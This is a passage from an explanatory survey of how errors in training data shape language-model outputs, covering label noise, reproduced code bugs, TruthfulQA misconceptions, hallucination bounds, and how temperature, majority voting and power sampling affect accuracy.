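
A short calculation suggests why the noise did so little harm. When 80% of answers are random, the first digit is still right in 28% of the examples, because 20% have correct answers and one in ten of the random answers, another 8%, starts with the right digit by chance. Each of the other nine digits appears in only 8% of the examples, so greedy decoding picks the right one. Once the first digit matches the true sum, the rest of the answer is also more likely to be correct.

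The networks' own mistakes did more damage than random answers at a similar level of accuracy. Most wrong digits were off by one, and missing digits were concentrated near the end of the answer. To test how much the form of an error mattered, Lee and colleagues planted artificial mistakes of these kinds, changing or deleting some of the last three digits, and found that these also did more harm than random numbers. If enough of them entered the data, the next round of training produced a worse network, whose answers made the following round's data worse still, until performance collapsed. Networks trained for more rounds could withstand more errors.

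A network can memorize individual mistakes and still learn the rule. The researchers retested the networks on 19-digit problems whose wrong answers had gone into the training data. After further rounds, the networks got fewer of these problems right because they were learning the wrong answers. They could still solve longer problems, apparently by treating the wrong answers as exceptions. Random errors seem to do little harm to other problems because the network learns nothing from them that it can apply there, whereas it can easily drop the last digit in any problem.

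### Scattered and confusable labels

Exceptions are easy to recognize in addition because it has one exact rule, but sorting messages by topic has no such rule. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026), Khan and Misri studied label noise by changing some of the 2,818 training labels for Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question and picks one of the listed answers, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Scattered noise replaced a label with another option chosen at random. Confusable noise always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose, so questions about logging in might be labelled as questions about passwords.

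The table shows accuracy on 1,065 new messages with clean labels, alongside the average probability that the model gave to its chosen answer.

| Changed labels | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, scattered | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, scattered | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, scattered | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Confidence fell much faster than accuracy as scattered noise increased. With 40% of labels wrong, the model's top answer was still right 78% of the time, but its average confidence was 54%. That is close to the 60% that a model would give the right answers if it knew them all and matched the label frequencies. Sampling from the model's probabilities would therefore turn much of the label noise into mistakes that taking the top answer avoids. Part of the fall in confidence may come from the last stage of training, which adjusts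 the model's temperature using a sample of the same noisy labels.

At 20%, confusable noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and scattered noise by 3.4. Both left 80% of labels correct, so a learner that chose the most common label for each kind of message should still get the clear-cut kinds right. The difference arises with ambiguous messages. Suppose 55% of messages with some wording are about logging in and 45% are about passwords. If confusable noise changes a fifth of the login labels to "password" and a fifth of the password labels to some third topic, "login" falls to 44% and "password" rises to 36% + 11% = 47%, so the most common label is now wrong. Scattered noise removes about the same proportion of both labels, so "login" stays ahead.

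More data reduces the harm from scattered errors. At a 20% error rate, they lowered the score by 3.4 points with the full set of messages and by 5.6 points with half as many. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples when the errors were scattered, but only about 455 when they were confusable.

Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and the experiment doesn't show whether confusable errors do more harm because they are consistent or because the wrong option is plausible. Redirecting each label to a fixed but arbitrary wrong option would have separated these explanations. The researchers also used the test messages to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. But a much simpler classifier that uses only words and short strings of characters also showed the gap. At 40% noise, it lost 19.5 points to scattered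 errors and 35.1 to confusable ones.

Realistic labelling mistakes probably lie between the two. A different language model labelled the test messages and disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 33 of these disagreements, the message had named options to choose from. The second model picked the confusable option in 11 to 18 of those 33, depending on how the researchers identified that option. Picking among the wrong options at random would give about 9.

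### From small networks to large ones

By planting errors, researchers can establish causes that they could not establish by observing a large model. Nobody knows how often each claim appears in the training text of a commercial model, or which claims share a source. In these experiments, researchers changed only the form of the errors or the number of experts and saw the result change. The direction of such effects is more likely to carry over to large models than the magnitude. A share of 59% in a network trained only on algebra is of little use for predicting how a commercial model would handle contradictory claims about history.

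Size alone did not make networks prefer truth to a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov also trained networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. The correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors, and within one percentage point of 50% against a consistent false rule. These networks were trained on less than half of their corpus, and even the largest are far smaller than leading commercial models.

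Larger networks may become better at learning falsehoods that follow a pattern. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten wrong answers appeared. The networks partly learned this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution still beat the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so the networks may have become less certain of the mathematics without preferring the falsehood.

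These corpora also lack clues about the author that real text contains. The simulated experts all write in the same style, so a paragraph does not indicate whether its author is reliable. On the web, a writer's vocabulary or choice of website can reveal their level of expertise, as a rating does in chess.

A small corpus also contains little that contradicts a false rule. Krestnikov added checks that linked the answers to other kinds of problem, so that a wrong answer would lead to conflicts later in the text. The smallest network then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47% with the false rule alone. In the 86-million-parameter network, the figure rose from 51% to 60.5%. These figures are less reliable than the main results because Krestnikov did not measure the share against a full list of errors here. They do suggest that a falsehood is harder to learn when it conflicts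 with the rest of the training text, as many false claims on the web do.

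## Programmers' bugs and popular misconceptions

Ordinary text contains errors that nobody inserted on purpose, and many of them recur across writers. Programmers make the same mistakes in similar places, and people repeat the same myths about goldfish and broken mirrors. The most probable continuation of such text may therefore be wrong.

### Reproducing known bugs

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested code models on mistakes that programmers had made and later fixed. The mistakes came from open-source Java projects, and each involved a single statement, such as a call to the wrong method. The researchers gave each model the code that came before the mistake, let it write the next 64 tokens, and checked whether the result matched the bug or the fix. They used 16,899 cases in which the preceding code was the same in both versions, so the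 prompt favoured neither.

| Model | Matched the bug | Matched the fix | Matched neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex (Davinci) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

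Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, was tested on places where programmers had written a bug that was later fixed. It reproduced the bug almost twice as often as it wrote the fix. Bugs of this kind occur only about once in 1,600 lines, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Codex's code was faulty. Places where many programmers would make a mistake are also more likely to end up in such a test, so even a perfect imitator would do badly on it. Codex wrote the fix in 13% of cases, avoiding a mistake that a person had made.

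Adding a comment just before the line brought Codex close to one bug per fix. But another program had written these comments after reading the corrected line, so they may have revealed the fix. When that program read the buggy line instead, Codex still improved, to about 1.6 bugs per fix, while every PolyCoder and CodeGen model got worse. The effect of commenting alone probably lies between these results. Jesse and colleagues suspect that comments steer a model towards the more reliable, well-commented code in its training data.

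### Continuing a careless author's code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, describes a more direct test of this idea. Researchers gave Codex some prompts containing good code and others containing subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy prompts, even though the researchers had told it to write correct code. They concluded that it could do better, because it did so after good code. They also thought the bugs were unlikely to have merely confused the model, since similar bugs are common in the code it learned from. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size.

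An imitator should behave this way, because a bug is evidence that its author is careless. Suppose that 20% of programmers are careless and put a bug in 30% of their functions, while the rest do so in 2%. A function by an unknown programmer then has a 7.6% chance of containing a bug. After one buggy function, the probability that its author is careless rises to 79%, and the chance of a bug in the author's next function rises to 24%. After a clean function, that chance falls to 6.2%. A small model that cannot recognize bugs has to predict 7.6% in both cases, which would explain why the gap grows with model size.

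A model therefore lowers its training loss by predicting more bugs after a bug, but a user whose code has a bug still wants the next function to work. A low temperature would help in this example, because even the careless programmers usually write correct functions.

Models can also fail after buggy code because they continue it as if it were correct. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes experiments in which models had to finish a program whose opening lines would cause a failure if completed in the usual way. With correct openings, 41% to 55% of the models' programs passed the tests at the first attempt, but with the altered ones only 0.5% to 3% did. In some cases the models' most common completions stayed the same, which is close to the opposite of imitating a careless author. To succeed, the models would have had to work around the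 earlier lines, which programmers rarely need to do in good code. A fall in the number of working programs therefore does not by itself show that a model has started to write worse code.

### Checking what was in the training data

Codex's training data is not public, so Jesse and colleagues could not tell whether it was repeating bugs from that data. In January 2026, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues reused the same 16,899 pairs in *Model See, Model Do?*, with models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code. They searched a compressed index of the collection for each bug and each fix, with some surrounding code.

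The last column of the results table shows how often StarCoder2-7B, one of the models, gave the fix a higher average probability per token than the bug.

| Found in the training data | Pairs | Share of pairs | Fix more probable per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 57% |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 44% |

The index stores 50-character samples, and a bug often differs from its fix by only a few characters. A sample of the surrounding code could therefore match both versions even if the collection contained only one, so the "both" group may be too large.

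The researchers then had each model complete the code five times at a temperature of 0.8. The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes in all four groups, even where only the fix had been in the training data. This tendency was strongest when they had seen only the bug. Seeing a particular bug therefore makes a model more likely to write it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because bugs also outnumbered fixes when the model had seen neither. The models may have learned the kinds of mistakes that programmers make, and the test again includes only places where someone made one.

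SmolLM3, another of the models, also gave the fix a higher probability per token when it had seen only the fix, and the bug a higher one when it had seen only the bug. A third model, Mellum-4B, shows the same reversal on the geometric mean of the token probabilities but not on perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is one divided by that mean, so the two results conflict and at least one set of figures must be wrong.

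On another measure, the probability of the least likely token, the fix scored higher in 68% to 79% of pairs, whatever the models had seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rate the fix as better but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that the chance of writing a line is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short lines, and the fixes were longer on average. If a bug has five tokens with a probability of 80% each and its fix has eight with 85% each, the fix scores higher on both the average and the least likely token, but the model writes the bug 33% of the time and the fix 27%.

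Long-lived bugs may be especially likely to spread. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits, or recorded changes to the project, compared with 6,169 for all pairs. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those it avoided. Programmers copy code between projects, and a later fix may never reach the copies. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of files in The Stack v2 are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fix a bug. On those figures, roughly 3% of the files have a bug that someone has already fixed elsewhere.

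Bugs remain widespread in AI-written code, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated to cover 126 studies up to June 2026. The most common are functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The studies cover different models, languages and kinds of bug, so they don't give a single current error rate. The survey cites an early study of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of the tool's code contained security vulnerabilities. It names flawed training code as one cause of bugs, but attributes a substantial share of them to hallucination, in which a model makes up something plausible but false. Better training code would not necessarily prevent bugs caused by hallucination.

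### Questions that invite a myth

When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, the language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better imitator of its training text would make fewer such mistakes. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Many people have written that, so a better imitator might give the same answer more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer like this an imitative falsehood, meaning that it is likely given the model's training text.

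TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories, written to provoke answers that repeat popular misconceptions. An answer counted as true if it avoided false statements, so "I have no comment" and similar replies were true but not informative. A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model. The table shows the results for GPT-3 at different sizes, with greedy decoding and a standard prompt.

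| Parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Larger models gave fewer true answers, mainly because they gave fewer that were true but uninformative, such as the smallest model's reply to the mirror question, "You smash a mirror". About 20% of informative answers were true at every model size. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which measured how much probability they assigned to fixed sets of true and false answers. Evasive replies could not have raised scores there, so having fewer of them does not fully explain the decline.

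The researchers also put the largest model at a disadvantage when they chose 437 of the questions, because they discarded any that it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, it scored slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model but worse than the two smaller ones. A separate family of models, GPT-Neo/J, showed a similar decline even though the researchers hadn't used it to choose the questions.

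The best evidence that the models were repeating myths comes from control questions that differed from the originals by one to three words. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on the control questions. Sampling at temperature 1 instead of greedy decoding did not change the overall trend on the original questions.

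The model was trained to imitate people but was much less truthful than a person, partly because the person could look things up. Another cause is probably that people who don't believe a superstition have little reason to write about it, so believers write more than their share of the text on broken mirrors.

### Newer models and easier shortcuts

Newer models no longer become less truthful as they get larger. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Truthfulness also seemed to improve with size among recent base models, although these still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which have had further tuning.

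*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found the same turning point in 14 families of models. Among smaller models, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, but above a certain size, which varied by family, the two rose together. Two families trained on carefully selected text, Phi and Gemma, showed no decline at any size tested. This is consistent with the decline coming from myths in the training text, though the families may differ in other ways.

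High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA are weaker evidence of truthfulness than they appear. *Gaming TruthfulQA* describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer, similar in length and format where possible. But *Judging by the Cover* shows that simple cues, such as word count and the number of negations, still help distinguish true answers from false ones.

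Larger base models may have recovered because the standard prompt contains several trivia questions with accurate answers. Someone who answers those correctly is less likely than the average writer to believe that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that picks up on this should give accurate answers too, even if the myth is more common in its training text overall.

### Imitating writers who are usually right

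The same idea explains how bugs in a prompt could lead to more bugs. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers into "personas" based on shared features, such as a formal style and certain beliefs. If reliable writers have enough in common, a model can learn to imitate them as a group, even on subjects where most writers are wrong.

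Suppose 60% of writers repeat a myth and 40% give the correct answer. If 30% of all writers are careful and 90% of those are correct, only about 19% of the others are correct. With no clue about the writer, the myth is the more probable answer. Once the probability that the writer is careful exceeds 44%, the correct answer becomes more probable, and lowering the temperature favours it. This doesn't help with errors that careful writers also make.

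Lin and colleagues had already found that the prompt could have this kind of effect. When the prompt contained answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, 11% of GPT-3's informative answers were true, compared with 19% with the standard prompt. The share rose to 34% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a professor who avoids common myths and says "I have no comment" unless certain. The professor prompt also raised the share of all answers that were true from 20% to 58%, but nearly all of the increase came from uninformative answers.

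Joshi and colleagues looked for a persona inside Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer would be true, using its internal activity before it began to answer. The classifier did better than chance, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Researchers tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as true before tuning and 74% afterwards. Tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Tuning on ordinary trivia did not increase the share of true answers, so the gain did not come simply from practice at answering questions.

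Part of the gain may still come from how the questions are written, since many rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions, tuning on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers than that it can learn one of giving true answers.

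Joshi and colleagues studied where personas come from by training small networks on equations attributed to invented authors. Each symbol had a "true" meaning and a "false" one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The network could then predict how a generally truthful author would use a symbol that was absent from that author's training equations. Without these groups, its predictions were unreliable, and it tended to predict the false meaning even for the most truthful author.

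The networks learned that certain authors agree with one another. They could not have been detecting truth, because the researchers had chosen at random which meaning counted as true. A group of authors with consistent false beliefs would be just as easy to learn, much as the planted false rule was in the algebra corpora. A persona makes a real model more truthful only if the writers it groups together are reliable.

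### Errors that nobody wrote

Language models also state falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower limit on how often this happens for facts that no general rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The limit applies to calibrated models, which here means that statements the model generates with a given probability appear about that often in ordinary text.

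Suppose a model learns from a million true posts, each about one person's lunch, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, takes this 20% as the chance that the next post would report a new lunch. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never read about. But the model cannot tell which of those lunches happened, and far more of them did not happen than did, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

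The exact result is that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

false statements ≥ m − c − 300(F/H) − 7/√n

where m is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. The term c measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. With 100,000 possible false lunches for every real one and a miscalibration of 2%, the limit is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.007, so at least 17% of the model's statements about lunch are false.

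This version of the result assumes that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the result also needs an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Without it, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and the limit can become meaningless.

The limit is also useless when there are few possible falsehoods. Each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, so the third term alone would be 300/364, or 82%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) replaced that term with one that equals 2/364 for birthdays, and extended the proof to cover prompts, as well as replies of "I don't know". With 100 million training examples, of which 20% are birthdays mentioned only once, the new limit is 18% minus the miscalibration. They also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this limit.

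Neither result shows that every system must hallucinate. A program that answers from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. The proofs also don't explain invented book titles, since most real titles appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all.

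More training data can reduce invented errors but not copied ones. With enough text, a model would have seen every birthday it might otherwise make up, but it would still learn any myths the text contains.

Lowering the temperature doesn't fix either problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. At a temperature near zero, a model that has no information about a date will usually give the same answer every time, but that answer is no more likely to be right. GPT-3 already gave the same wrong answer about goldfish, that their memory lasts three seconds, however the researchers worded the question.

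## Lower temperature and majority votes in language models

A chess network chooses a move by writing a few characters, but a language model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. Temperature acts on each token separately, so at a low temperature the model can reach an answer that is neither its most common one nor the one that ends its most probable response.

### Tokens, whole responses and final answers

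Suppose a model solves a word problem by picking a method and then writing a number. It picks method A 44% of the time, B 30% and C 26%. Method A gives the answer 10 in 24% of all responses and 12 in another 20%. Method B always gives 20, and C always gives 12.

With greedy decoding, the model picks method A and answers 10. The most probable full response, at 30%, uses method B and answers 20. But the most common final answer is 12, which the model reaches by two different methods and gives 46% of the time.

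Researchers call a procedure sharpening if it shifts probability towards outputs a model already favours. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The table shows the effect of doing this to the probabilities of tokens, whole responses or final answers.

| Final answer | As learned | Sharpening each token | Sharpening whole responses | Sharpening final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
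| 10 | 24% | 32.5% | 22.6% | 16.0% |
| 12 | 46% | 41.8% | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| 20 | 30% | 25.6% | 35.3% | 25.1% |
| Winner as T approaches 0 | | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that a low token temperature is not equivalent to sharpening whole responses. Write α for 1/T. Token temperature gives each possible first token the weight

(Σ p(response))^α

where the sum runs over all responses that begin with that token. Sharpening whole responses gives it the weight

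Σ p(response)^α.

With α = 2, token temperature gives method A a weight of 0.44², or 0.194, while sharpening whole responses gives it 0.24² + 0.20², or 0.098. Method B gets 0.09 either way, because it has only one continuation. Token temperature therefore favours openings with many moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole responses favours openings with a single very likely one. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole responses helps with reasoning, where a token can look promising but lead only to unlikely continuations.

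Neither method accounts for meaning, which is the problem behind Stewart's example of the person who often doesn't know what day it is. Stewart also imagines replacing half the occurrences of "an" in the training text with "zn". Each spelling would then compete separately with "a", so greedy decoding would choose "a" more often and produce fewer words that start with a vowel.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

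After their chess experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared the models' answers with reference answers by exact wording, shared words and meaning, and report that lowering the temperature improved performance. Answers in this test are usually short, so sharpening the probability distribution over each token should have nearly the same effect as sharpening the distribution over whole answers.

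Lowering the temperature can improve a base model's accuracy much more than that of a tuned version of the same model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Sampling at T = 0.25 raised the base model's accuracy from 39.0% to 63.1% and the tuned version's from 73.1% to 75.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the tuned version did slightly worse at the lower temperature.

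A low temperature can also remove errors that come from the model's own poor predictions, so removing human mistakes may not account for all of the base model's gain. Real models don't match human frequencies exactly. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a dataset in which about 40 people had guessed the next word after each of 2,687 openings. They measured the difference between two sets of frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, while GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64 at T = 1 and by 0.61 at T = 0.5.

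Several recent models perform almost equally well at T = 0 and T = 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the two settings on 1,094 knowledge questions with four open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. The share of questions on which a model recalled everything asked for changed by less than half a percentage point. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a model answered correctly in 49 of 156 runs at T = 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at T = 1, across all prompting and reasoning setups. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

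One reason is that a model may put nearly all its probability on one option, as Cui and Yu found under some conditions, so changing the temperature has little effect. An unchanged average can also hide large changes on individual questions. If a model answers one two-option question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its average is 50% at T = 1. Near T = 0, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its average is still 50%.

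Reasoning can even reverse the effect of temperature. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), temperature hardly affected the two Gemma 4 models' performance on engineering tasks, and other models got worse as it rose when they answered without reasoning. But gpt-oss 20B did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first. A model that reasons at length may be able to correct an unlucky token later, and some variety may help it abandon a bad approach.

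At temperatures above 1, some models stop producing coherent text. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because they more often ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Excluding very unlikely tokens before sampling recovered most of the lost accuracy. These failures don't resemble human mistakes, so they reveal little about the demonstrators.

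### Whether users can set the temperature

La Rosa found that default temperatures mostly fall between 0.6 and 1. People who run an open-weight model themselves can choose any temperature, but companies that offer reasoning models over the internet often restrict it. Moonshot AI does not let users of its interface change the temperature of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, says that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

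According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models in the GPT-5 series generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when the user turns reasoning off. Users who cannot lower the temperature can still ask a question several times and compare the answers.

### Why the most probable text can be bad text

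In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne found the most probable output of a system that translated English into German. This is normally impractical because there are so many possible translations. But every added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found.

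The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences. The table compares exact search with greedy decoding and with beam search, a common method that here kept the ten most probable partial translations at each step. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
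| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The successful methods worked partly because they failed to find the mode. Suppose the system gives a 2% probability to ending the translation immediately, and 80% to each token of the best 20-token translation. The full translation then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, which is lower than the empty one's. Taking the exact mode would always leave this sentence blank, whereas sampling at T = 1 would leave it blank one time in 50 and usually produce one of many reasonable translations.

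The most probable translation is empty more often for longer sentences, because their probability is spread over more possible translations. It was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. A stronger system still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many results were only slightly longer than that minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length produced translations of about the right length, but they were no better than those from beam search.

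Talwar and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to sharpen its distribution over whole responses, with α = 4. The base model's responses became so short that they could not report a useful score. The tuned version's responses stayed a reasonable length, probably because it had learned suitable answer lengths from its earlier tuning.

Even without a bias towards short text, the mode can be unlike anything people write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence contains many tails. Writers likewise often choose the most predictable word, but not always.

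Greedy decoding can also get stuck in a loop, because repeating a phrase can make another repetition more likely, and always taking the top token rules out a less likely one that could end the loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B. With greedy decoding, the model looped in 28.8% of responses and had an accuracy of 60.6%. At T = 0.6, it looped in 18.0% and had an accuracy of 65.0%. The compression probably makes loops more common than in the original model. An even more heavily damaged 8-billion-parameter model looped almost every time at both settings.

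### Voting on the final answer

A model can avoid these problems by sampling many complete responses and returning the most common final answer, even if the responses reach it by different reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) call this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They show the model worked examples so that it reasons step by step, then sample up to 40 responses.

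In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM calculated the distance between the stops as 60 − 20, or 40 miles. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the right answer, 25 miles, so they counted as two votes for it despite their different reasoning.

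On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A much smaller model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting works because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

A response's probability was a poor guide to how much its vote should count. When Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM vote by the probability of the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%. Weighting by the average probability per token gave 74.1%, almost the same as counting all votes equally. The probability of a whole response falls with every token, so a few short responses can outweigh many longer ones. Choosing the most probable of the sampled responses also improved accuracy much less than voting did.

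Majority voting has the same weakness as a low temperature. The table shows how often the right answer wins the vote when the model gives that answer 40% of the time, with ties broken at random.

| Wrong answers | 1 response | 40 responses | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 10% each | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| One at 50%, several others sharing 10% | 40% | 25% | 7% |

Taking 40 votes almost always recovers the right answer when the errors are scattered, but when half the responses share one wrong answer, extra votes make a wrong result more likely. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes voting as the limiting case of sharpening the distribution over final answers, which is the case shown in the last column of the earlier table.

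Wang and colleagues found that the share of responses agreeing with the winning answer was a good indicator of accuracy, so users can treat low agreement as a reason not to trust an answer. But this doesn't work when many responses share the same error. In the table, the winning answer typically has about 40% of the votes when it is right and about 50% when it is wrong.

If a program can check answers, a single correct response is enough, even if all the others make the same mistake. When each response is right 40% of the time, at least one of five will be right 92% of the time. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that different temperatures solved different hard problems, so sampling at several temperatures could solve more problems than taking extra samples at one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (November 2026) found that mixing temperatures usually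 gives only a modest gain over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples.

### Sampling from sharpened responses

Karan and Du tried to sharpen whole responses without training the model, using a method they call power sampling. The target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to p(response)^α, and they found that α = 4 worked best. They could not calculate these probabilities exactly, because that would require adding up p(response)^α for every possible response.

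Instead, their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α q(new | old)]}

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when the program has the old one. The q terms correct for the fact that the program proposes some versions more often than others. The program attempts ten such rewrites before adding the next block. With enough attempts, this procedure would sample from the target exactly.

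The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The last column gives results for models tuned on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | T = 0.25 on each token | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
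| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

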